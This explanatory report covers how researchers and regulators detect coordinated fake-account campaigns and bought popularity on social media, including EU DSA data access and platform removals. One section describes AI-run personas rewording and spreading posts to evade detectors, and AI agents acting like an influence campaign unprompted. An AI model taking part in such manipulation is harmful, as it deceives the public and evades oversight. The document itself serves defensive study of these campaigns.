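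Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) make such a comparison in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* by shuffling the data 1,000 times. Each shuffle randomizes who shared what, but keeps the number of items each account shared and the number of accounts that shared each item. They then count how often two accounts are at least as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data. With the 12 headlines, every shuffle would produce at least eight matches, so the real eight are not evidence of coordination. With the obscure links, almost no shuffle would produce that many.

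Testing every pair of accounts can also produce many false links. Ten thousand accounts form nearly 50 million pairs, so a test that lets through 5% of coincidences would produce about 2.5 million false links. Pote and colleagues therefore apply a stricter cut-off that allows for the number of comparisons. Even so, the shuffling rules out only coincidence. Two strangers who love the same singer could still be linked without coordinating, because they will share far more of the same posts than chance would predict.

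### Combining several traces

For years, researchers set cautious thresholds without knowing which accounts belonged to a campaign. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested those thresholds on operations that Twitter had removed. They used 49 million tweets from campaigns in six countries or groups of countries, and compared the campaign accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a random campaign account gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the thresholds from earlier studies, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace. The best thresholds they could find raised it only to between 0.52 and 0.72.

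Researchers got better results by scoring each account on its centrality than by using a high similarity threshold. An account's centrality is high if it resembles many accounts that themselves resemble many others. Suppose one account has a similarity of 0.95 with a single other account, and a second has a similarity of 0.3 with forty. A high threshold keeps the first and drops the second, though the first pair could be a married couple with the same hobbies.

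Different campaigns left different traces, so the researchers also merged five networks, based on retweets, fast retweets, shared links, hashtag sequences and similar text. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones. Fast retweets connected 71% of the Cuban accounts but only 11% of those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. In the merged network, the average AUC was 0.83.

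Some of this success may come from the amount of data. The Chinese campaign accounts had about 2,660 tweets each, compared with 46 for each ordinary user, and an account with more posts has more chances to match others. Pote and colleagues later tried the method on 26 campaigns and found that centrality was a weak sign there. At least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts in each merged network were linked, so the average account was linked to most of the others.

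In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) keep a separate network for each trace and look for clusters that appear in several networks. A match between two accounts counts for less if many other people did the same thing or if a long time passed between the two actions. The time discount can differ between traces, since a retweet usually follows within minutes and a hashtag may last for days.

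Of 20 methods tested on 26 labelled campaigns, this one ranked best on average at finding large clusters made up mostly of campaign accounts. Its average rank was 3.1, just ahead of the 3.4 for a simpler method that looks for accounts mentioning the same users at about the same time. But the simpler method did slightly better across all six measures. The main advantage of combining traces is that an analyst doesn't need to know in advance which trace a campaign will leave. Looking only for shared retweets, for example, failed on the Iranian campaigns.

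### The apps behind the posts

Every tweet used to carry the name of the app that posted it, such as Twitter's own iPhone app or a scheduling tool. Pote and colleagues used this field to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They excluded very popular apps and apps with hardly any users, which left 496 apps and 21 million tweets from 8,597 accounts.

Some apps had names that imitated real ones, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". Another replaced the O in "iOS" with an identical-looking Greek letter. Five apps connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency posted through just 12 accounts, which only retweeted, mixing real news from outlets such as *The Guardian* with posts from fake local newspapers. Hourly activity in four of the apps rose and fell together, which suggests one operator controlled them all.

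The largest group consisted of 48 apps whose names began with "erased", followed by a number. They appeared in 12 campaigns that otherwise seemed unrelated. The researchers suspect a service that rented out access to several clients, but they couldn't check this because the apps no longer exist. Twitter might also have given deleted apps this label, in which case the shared name would not be evidence of who ran them.

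To measure how much the app field helps with detection, Pote and colleagues counted how many kinds of trace linked an account to any one other account more strongly than chance would. They tested this count on accounts from 26 campaigns mixed with ordinary accounts. With five traces (hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times), the median AUC was 0.56. Adding the app raised the median to 0.64 and improved the AUC for every campaign except Cuba's. Even then, a random campaign account would quite often score no higher than a random ordinary one.

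Outsiders can no longer use this method on X because the company has removed the field from the data it provides. The field would be harder to disguise than wording, since every account has to post through some kind of software, but an operator could still do it by controlling real phones or making software imitate the official app.

### Accounts that change in the same way

Ariyarathne and colleagues, who represent an account's activity as a string of letters, also tested their method on 32 state-linked operations. They split each string into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, then used file compression to measure how much each session differed from the one before. If two sessions follow the same pattern, a compressed file of both is hardly larger than a compressed file of one. An account that chats with friends in one session and sends out fifty links in the next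 gets a high score for that change.

Each account gets 20 numbers that describe how often its actions and content change a little or a lot. Accounts in the same campaign tended to have similar numbers, which differed from those of other campaigns. The software classified each account by comparing it with the most similar labeled accounts. Its average F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for posting times, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets. Half the accounts in the samples belonged to campaigns and half were ordinary, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67.

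The comparison gives the new method an advantage. When the software judged an account, it already had the correct labels for all the other accounts in the sample, including those in the same campaign, whereas the three older methods look for clusters without any labels. The result of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that the method can find the remaining members of a campaign when investigators already know some of them. It is much weaker evidence that the method could discover a new campaign, especially as campaigns differ so much. The researchers also tried several settings and reported the best. Results ranged from 0.71 for an operation in Qatar to 1.00 for one in China and one in Venezuela.

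### TikTok, where copying is normal

Researchers developed most of these methods on Twitter, where retweets and links are easy to compare. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied the standard method to 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. They found suspicious clusters of accounts by looking for identical hashtag sequences, synchronized posting and links to the same websites. Some of these accounts had nearly identical usernames and posted the same videos with AI-generated voices, often in a split-screen format that could help the videos evade moderation. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts.

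On TikTok, similar transcripts turned out to be useless for detecting coordination, as did replies to the same people and duets, in which a user's video plays beside somebody else's. Users copy each other for fun, so thousands may repeat the same words or use the same song without any plan. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* that people also reuse a video to disagree with it, so a politician's critic and supporter can look as if they are working together.

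Detection software can also miss coordination. If someone downloads a TikTok video and uploads it again, the sound stays the same, but TikTok gives the music a new identifier, and the description may change too. Software that looks only for matching identifiers or identical descriptions can therefore miss the copy. Wohlert and colleagues compared sound, images, descriptions and hashtags separately in 24,463 videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. Each comparison found different groups of accounts. Some accounts had similar usernames and were active only around the election, which looks suspicious but would also fit a party's local volunteers.

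### Fans, activists and like-minded strangers

The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found in tweets around the 2018 US midterms came from an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever somebody died from gun violence, the app tweeted to President Trump from its users' accounts, varying the wording. On one day, 404 accounts posted matching sequences of hashtags this way. The accounts were coordinated, and software wrote these posts, but the people behind them may well have been ordinary supporters of stricter gun laws who had signed up for this.

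Accounts can also resemble each other without anyone organizing them. Efstratiou and colleagues found that 96% of the 306 accounts in their network of Covid retweeters opposed the scientific consensus, for example on vaccines, compared with 29% of other accounts. Most of the 306 only retweeted in these discussions. The person they retweeted most, an anti-vaccine cardiologist, ranked only 385th in the discussion as a whole, so they weren't just retweeting whatever was popular.

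A hidden campaign could produce this pattern, but so could people who distrust vaccines and follow the same few doctors. The researchers say they can't determine intent. Their method selected the most central 1% of accounts, so it would have returned a group even if no one had coordinated. The network still shows whose posts received concentrated support, which is useful to know even if all 306 people were sincere.

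Training software on examples doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that a classifier did worse when its tests included legitimate communities or campaigns unlike those it had learned from. Similar behavior is evidence that accounts are coordinating, but not that they are hiding it. A few patterns are stronger evidence of both. In 2017, Pacheco and colleagues observed 23 accounts taking the same username within five days, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

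### Testing without the platforms' labels

Nearly all the accuracy figures for Twitter come from testing whether detectors can pick out accounts the company removed. Twitter didn't explain in detail how it identified those accounts. If it found some of them because they retweeted the same posts, a method that looks for shared retweets will score well partly because it repeats Twitter's work. The "ordinary" accounts in the test may also include a campaign that Twitter missed, and detecting it would count as a false alarm. Most of the removed operations date from before ChatGPT, so the tests can't show how well detectors work on AI-written posts.

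In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided these problems by adding invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages about the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. They then had a language model write posts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day, plus up to four that pushed an invented story. The researchers never posted the fake posts on Telegram. The table shows how well different detectors separated the fake channels from the real ones.

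| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Channels copy the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague story without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
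| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day, in each channel's own style | 0.87 |

Searching for shared links detected coordination perfectly until the campaign stopped using them. A language model lets an operator reword posts and spread them out with very little effort, so shared links, repeated wording and close timing now expose only careless campaigns. Comparing the meaning of posts was far more robust. The software represented each post's content as a list of numbers, which let it match an English post with a Russian one about the same claim. It found every campaign that published four posts a day per channel.

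The quiet campaign was harder to detect, despite a seemingly good score of 0.87. The ten channels ranked most suspicious would usually have included none of the ten fake ones. To catch eight of the fakes, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 32, so only one flagged channel in five was fake. Bot detectors have the same problem when bots are rare.

These false alarms were unevenly distributed. The detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect reports from public sources, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Comparing wording during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel produced a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages for that group are unreliable. But the reason for the errors is clear enough. Channels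 that repeat the same news agencies or official sources resemble a coordinated campaign. A platform that removed everything the detector flagged would silence some political communities much more than others.

### What AI personas can't easily vary

An AI-run account can change its wording, language and timing, but its posts still have to help the campaign, so they will tend to return to the same claim, candidate or website, or to boost the same accounts. The operator can make this less obvious by posting less, as in the quiet campaign, but each account then has a smaller effect. An AI swarm could make up for that with more accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested at most 20 channels, so their results don't show whether a thousand quiet accounts would be easier to find than ten.

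Some AI agents also leave visible signs of possible coordination. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents on Moltbook, the network for AI agents, for identical posts, matching activity times, numbered versions of the same name and replies to their own posts. It found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents (13.7%), but three or more in only 20. An agent that replies to itself isn't necessarily coordinating with anyone. Agents on Moltbook also have little reason to hide that they are automated, since everyone there expects them to be AI.

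Accounts can behave alike without anyone having planned it. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can behave like an influence campaign without a person directing them. Two people who ask the same model to comment on the day's news might also get similar posts, which would make their unconnected accounts look coordinated.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran into this problem when they replaced the real channels, except for some official ones, with 100 simulated channels all played by one language model. The simulated channels typically scored about 40 times higher for similar meaning than the real ones had. The detector that had found the louder campaigns in real data now did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. The fake channels also published more ordinary posts in this test, which made them harder to find, but the researchers think the similarity among the background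 channels mattered much more. People on real platforms write more varied posts than one model does, but if many of them start to write with AI, comparing meaning will become less useful.

In the simulation, a successful campaign could also hide among the channels it had persuaded. Some channels outside the campaign picked up its story and repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that an account's history, or evidence of who influenced whom, could help separate a campaign from the people it has persuaded, but they didn't test either idea. Both require posts that still exist, and attackers like those in Turkey delete theirs within minutes.

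## What can outsiders check and regulators require?

When an account deletes a post, outsiders usually lose access to it, but the platform may still have records of which device it came from and who saw it. Since October 2025, European Union law has let researchers apply for such internal records, but nearly a year later no one had obtained any.

### What only the platform can see

Suppose forty accounts write in different styles, post at different hours and talk about different hobbies until the week of an election. They look unrelated to other users, but the platform can see that all forty log in from the same four phones and were created in one afternoon. Device and network records are harder to vary than wording, though an operator can buy more phones or route traffic through other people's connections. These records also produce false matches, since thousands of students may share one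 university's internet address.

The platform also records which accounts had a post on their screens and for how long. Outsiders get a total view count at best, and bots can inflate it. Once a platform has identified a network of fake accounts, it can subtract the network's own views and count the other accounts that saw its posts. Eady and colleagues had no such viewing records for the Russian posts of 2016.

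*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller said that platforms probably also hold data such as profiles of individual users, flags on problematic content and the results of experiments they constantly run on their own features.

Even complete records would leave gaps. TikTok can check whether the 25,000 accounts that became active before Romania's 2024 election shared devices, but its records wouldn't show whether somebody paid the operators by bank transfer.

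### What each outside method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Official research interface | What public accounts posted and roughly how many reactions they got | Who saw the posts, and what was in those deleted before collection |
| Test accounts | What the platform shows an account with a known history | How many real people see the same thing |
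| Browser extensions | What particular real people had in their feeds | What other people saw, and what the volunteers saw in phone apps |
| Keyword counts | How a story's share of public posts changed | Whether the authors were genuine and whether anyone believed them |

Test accounts are best for measuring how a feed responds to one change, such as a different age or a different set of followed accounts. Browser extensions are better for measuring exposure, but they need many volunteers. If a fake campaign reaches one user in 1,000, a study with 600 volunteers has a 55% chance of including nobody it reached. Keyword counts need no special access to anyone's feed, but they work only for stories with distinctive words, like the one about Zelenska and Cartier. None of the four methods can identify the person behind an account unless that person makes a mistake.

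Research interfaces cover the most posts but still omit many. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election. They saved every post the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 in all, and then looked for the same posts through the research interfaces. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

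The Instagram figure is out of date because it largely reflects an old rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. That rule excluded 49% of the posts in the test feed. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude 2.5%. Researchers' access therefore depends heavily on how a company defines public data, and a company can remove a large gap quickly by changing its definition.

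Deleted posts are a harder problem to solve. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available, including 46% of the political posts and 21% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about a tenth of the posts were political, so their exact rate of loss is uncertain. A researcher who collected the same feed in March would therefore find about 7% political posts, when the true share had been about 10%. Some of the missing videos had more than a million plays.

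TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared from the interface. New videos can take up to 48 hours to appear there. Quickly deleted posts like those in the Turkish attacks would leave no trace in such a system.

The interfaces also leave out information about the posts they do include. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 fields of data to the browser but offered researchers 100. Meta doesn't document the missing fields, so Bekavac and Mayer guessed from their names that some record fact-checks, reduced distribution or suspected AI content. Many of the others may be of no use. But without a record of reduced distribution, a researcher can't tell whether a post did badly because people ignored it or because the platform showed it to fewer people.

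### Why published code isn't an audit

X has published the weights in its ranking formula but not the trained model whose predictions those weights multiply. Suppose the model gives posts from Party A a 4% chance of a reply and posts from Party B a 2% chance. If replies have a weight of 5, they add 0.20 to the score of a Party A post and 0.10 to the score of a Party B post. An auditor who reads the formula will find nothing wrong, because it treats both parties alike. The model may predict more replies for Party A because readers argue more under its posts, or because the model learned from fake replies.

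To find out, the auditor would need the model, its training data, a log of what X showed people, and proof that X runs the published code. The auditor could then retrain the model without the reactions of known fake accounts and see which posts lose their places. Test accounts can't show this, but they can check whether the live feed behaves as the code suggests.

### The loss of cheap data from X

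Twitter (now X) ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X continued to sell its data, and *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) puts the price of one commercial tier at $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that data X sells to anyone who pays can't be too sensitive for vetted researchers. This is a strong reply to X's appeal to confidentiality, but it doesn't settle what users would want.

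The loss helps explain why most tests of bot and coordination detectors still use old Twitter data. Researchers could in principle scrape posts (use software to copy what a website displays), but X's terms prohibited it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. About 25 services qualify. Under Article 34, each must assess every year what the law calls systemic risks. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive arm, lists "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" among them. The assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, for instance by changing their feed algorithms.

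The law doesn't define how much manipulation is too much, and the companies write the assessments themselves. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports don't show whether users are safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It isn't clear what share of the AI-generated videos on TikTok this was, so the number could reflect good detection or a very large amount of AI content.

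Outside auditors also review the companies' compliance. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, they have mostly checked only procedures, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first cycle. But Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rejected the site's reasons for not checking users' ages and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

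Outsiders can't always see a platform's risk report when it would be most useful. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the European Commission consider releasing one of X's reports. The Commission declined, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential.

Article 38 requires each large platform to offer at least one feed option that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled one. While a user has the non-profiled option on, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them.

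A feed without profiling protects users' privacy better than it protects them from manipulation. Instead of showing posts chronologically, it could show everyone the most-liked videos in their country. It would then work much like a trending list, and bought likes could push a video into every user's feed at once.

### How requests for data have fared

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get platform data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Researchers who want public posts apply to the platform under Article 40(12). To get internal data, they need a national regulator to vet them under Article 40(4), and the regulator then sends the request to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

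The vetted route opened at the end of October 2025. In a survey a month earlier, 103 researchers said they planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. At an even pace, regulators would have received about 330 requests by 19 May 2026. They had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said that no researcher yet had access. Bruns still reported no approvals in mid-September.

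In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team requested TikTok data on paid political content in Romania, including reshares outside the app and posts that users had reported. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The team couldn't prove that its members were university researchers because it had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't use.

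Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. Some of this strictness is justified, since the data can reveal what private people watch and report. But a team that had helped pilot the procedure still failed, which suggests that few researchers could succeed without those lawyers and security staff. The request also didn't mention device records, so even full approval might not have revealed who ran the 25,000 accounts.

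The route to public data has produced one clear success, a court ruling against X. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, wanted X's data to look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour around Hungary's 2026 election, but X refused. On 17 February, an appeals court in Berlin ordered X to give the group access without quotas until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) says the ruling confirms that researchers have a right of access they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue where they are based rather than in Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering work for the group and for the organization that helped it sue. They acknowledge that other German courts don't have to follow the decision.

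Few researchers can go to court over every refusal. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues cite the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

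### The cases against TikTok and X

In December 2024, the Commission opened its investigation of TikTok over the Romanian election. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, stresses that the Commission had neither found TikTok guilty nor decided on a fine. The Commission was also examining elections in other countries for evidence of how TikTok handles manipulation. TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, but outsiders can't tell from this how many it missed.

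In a separate case, the Commission preliminarily found on 6 November 2026 that TikTok had not done enough about the risks of its For You feed. It was concerned that the feed keeps serving similar videos to people who watch content about, for example, mental health problems. EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on what users say they want. A final decision along those lines would affect how the feed ranks videos, although this case isn't about elections or fake accounts. TikTok had not yet been fined under the DSA.

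X received the first such fine, €120 million, in December 2025. The Commission objected to X's advertising archive, its treatment of researchers and its blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of the fine to researchers' access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that, under the decision, platforms may not ban scraping by contract or use prices to restrict research.

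Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of extending its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it. A coalition of technology researchers has asked to join the case on the Commission's side. The court had not ruled by late September.

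Under its action plan, which the European Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, X must screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from scraping it. X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. National regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the audit, and the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

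Bekavac and Palmieri welcome the plan but note that X promises only "appropriate volumes of data", which nobody has defined. X could approve every applicant and still provide only half of what users see. They propose that the auditor collect posts with test accounts and check how many of those posts the research interface returns, as Bekavac and Mayer did with Instagram and TikTok. X could also drop its contractual ban on scraping and still block scrapers technically.

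The fine left open whether X has done enough about manipulated feeds. When the Commission imposed it, it was still investigating X's handling of information manipulation, as it had been since December 2023, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. In January 2026, the Commission announced a further investigation that covers X's recommender systems.

### The United States

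American regulators have much less power over feeds, because free-speech law protects a platform's choice of posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. It reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state therefore can't make a platform change its mix of posts to correct what the state sees as bias.

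The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the same protection covers a feed algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards. X says it has removed nearly all hand-written rules from its ranking, which might bring its feed closer to that category, but it still filters posts for spam and safety.

Even a duty to disclose can conflict with free-speech law. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against California and held that the state probably couldn't force platforms to report how they moderate categories such as disinformation and hate speech. The DSA's risk reports cover similar topics, so a US law requiring such reports would face the same objection.

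The federal government has also cut back its own monitoring. In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. Much of the public evidence about Russian videos before the 2026 midterms came instead from journalists and volunteers, who cannot compel platforms to hand over their records.

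American researchers can apply for data under Article 40. Bruns notes that applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but they must study risks there. Working with European regulators can also be risky. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a US House committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the US government has sanctioned some people involved in enforcing the DSA.

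### China

On paper, China bans fake popularity more directly than the EU does. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid platforms from using algorithms to register false accounts, fake likes and reposts, or manipulate trending lists and search rankings. Platforms must also let users turn off personalized recommendations, much as Article 38 requires in Europe, and must register influential algorithms with the government.

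Under the same rules, platforms must give prominent places, including spots on trending lists, to content that fits "mainstream" values. A platform that lifts an official slogan onto its list is therefore following the law, even though a company that buys the same spot for a celebrity is breaking it. The state already had great power over these lists before 2022. In June 2020, regulators made Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, suspend its trending list for a week.

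Anyone can record which topics appear on Weibo's trending list from minute to minute. When a topic suddenly disappears, the recording doesn't show whether people lost interest, Weibo removed fake activity or a censor intervened. Weibo's internal records might show which, but China has no equivalent of Article 40 that gives independent researchers the right to request them.

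## Can platforms remove fake popularity or stop counting it?

A platform that finds a network of fake accounts can remove them, or leave them up and stop counting their activity. Platforms mostly talk publicly about removal. Cluley (2026) reports in *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* that X told British MPs it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. That is about 2.2 million a day, so X presumably caught most of them soon after registration. The figure doesn't show how many fake accounts X missed.

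### The Chinese network and the data centres

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. In these posts, the accounts said that data centres strain the electricity grid and push up household bills. Some of the posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich.

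X published a few sample posts but no list of accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. It also didn't explain how it had linked the accounts to China, how many people had seen the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. It said only that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but didn't make clear how many of these accounts it had suspended.

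Darren Linvill, who helped measure the spread of Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy, searched for the posts in a Clemson University archive of suspended accounts, using an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X seems to have acted before these accounts could gain an audience, but they are fewer than a third of the 200, and some of the others may have drawn engagement.

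X's announcement seven months later got 3.2 million views. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, supports the removal but objects that politicians were already describing 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. Much of the opposition is real. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on data centres, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

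Twitter used to share such data with researchers. In October 2022 it gave them 705,864 tweets from six networks that had targeted that year's US midterms. DiResta, whose team at Stanford University analysed the tweets, reports that 592,333 of them, or 84%, had no likes. With the same kind of data about the 2026 network, outsiders could have answered most of the open questions within days.

X disclosed little more in October 2026, when it announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026) notes in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X didn't say how many belonged to each country. In 2024, X suspended about 13,000 accounts every nine minutes, though most were probably ordinary spam.

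Two weeks later, the research company Graphika reported that accounts linked to China's Spamouflage network were still posing as American voters on X. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, describes one that appeared to have replaced a removed account. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posted pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked or bought it. An operator who can do either doesn't need to build a new audience after a removal.

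YouTube has had to repeat its removals too. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) records that the company closed 3,715 channels in one stage of an investigation into China-linked operations, and Google (2026) lists another 1,763, apparently from the same investigation. The second number may be smaller because the network was shrinking or because Google found less of it.

### What mass suspensions achieved in Turkey

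The evidence from Turkey is better because researchers could count fake trends before and after Twitter removed accounts. In February 2023, Elmas checked 195,116 accounts that had helped create fake trends since 2015 by posting messages and quickly deleting them. Twitter had suspended 22% of the accounts, and another 19% had disappeared, perhaps because their operators had closed them. The other 59% still existed, although some had stopped creating fake trends, possibly because Twitter had restricted them without saying so. Accounts seen in more than 20 attacks on the trending list were no more likely to be gone than accounts seen in one.

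The table shows the average share of fake trends among Turkey's top five.

| Period | Share of fake trends | What happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 47% | New accounts had replaced those lost in a February purge |
| 2020 | 21% | Many accounts stopped attacking around August 2019 |
| November 2020 | 11% | No large purge |
| January to November 2021 | 30% | A new network of accounts started in early 2021 |
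| March 2022 | 10% | More than 10,000 accounts stopped in October and November 2021 |
| November 2022 | 20% | New accounts started after the purge and again in June |

These figures are probably too low because they come from a 1% sample of tweets, but the sample should show the rises and falls correctly. Not every fall was due to suspensions. During 2020, Twitter may have blocked attacks in another way, or customers may have ordered fewer during the pandemic lockdown.

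The 2021 purge seems to have given Twitter several months of relief. That could protect an election if the purge came early enough. But of the accounts that stopped attacking in June 2018, when Turkey held a general election, 85% had started before that month, and new accounts began attacking at about the same time.

The operators seem to have kept accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who did. Among the accounts that still existed in 2023, 65% were first used in an attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% within three months. Twitter could therefore remove every account it caught and still face the same attack from another batch. The trending list remained vulnerable because Twitter kept counting deleted posts.

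### Closing the list or explaining it

Facebook closed its trending list in June 2018, after trying it with and without editors. Two years earlier, former contractors had accused the editors of suppressing conservative news. Facebook then dismissed the editors and relied more on software, which within days promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Facebook said at the closure that the list had accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, so readers probably lost little. Closing the list removed one target for manipulation, but manipulators could still buy reactions to posts in the feed. There seems to be no public measurement of whether they did so more often afterwards.

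Twitter kept its trending list and in September 2020 began adding context to it. It pinned a representative post beside some trends, and its staff wrote short descriptions of why others were popular. This could help readers understand a puzzling name on the list, but it didn't change how topics got there. Fake trends made up 30% of Turkey's top five for most of the following year. That is weak evidence against the descriptions, since Twitter added them to only some trends and may have written few for Turkey. After Musk bought the company in 2022, it laid off the team that wrote them.

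Software still compiles X's trending list, and the company also uses its chatbot, Grok, to summarize some news topics. If a chatbot summarizes a fake trend from the posts about it, it may fluently explain why people are discussing the topic, as if the interest were real. X has published code for its For You feed, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the trending list now ignores deleted posts or gives some accounts less weight.

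### Counting signals that are harder to fake

Twitter could have blocked the Turkish attacks by counting only posts that had stayed up for ten minutes, or by recalculating a topic's score whenever someone deleted a post. The ten-minute wait would hardly have affected other trends, which typically took about an hour to reach the list.

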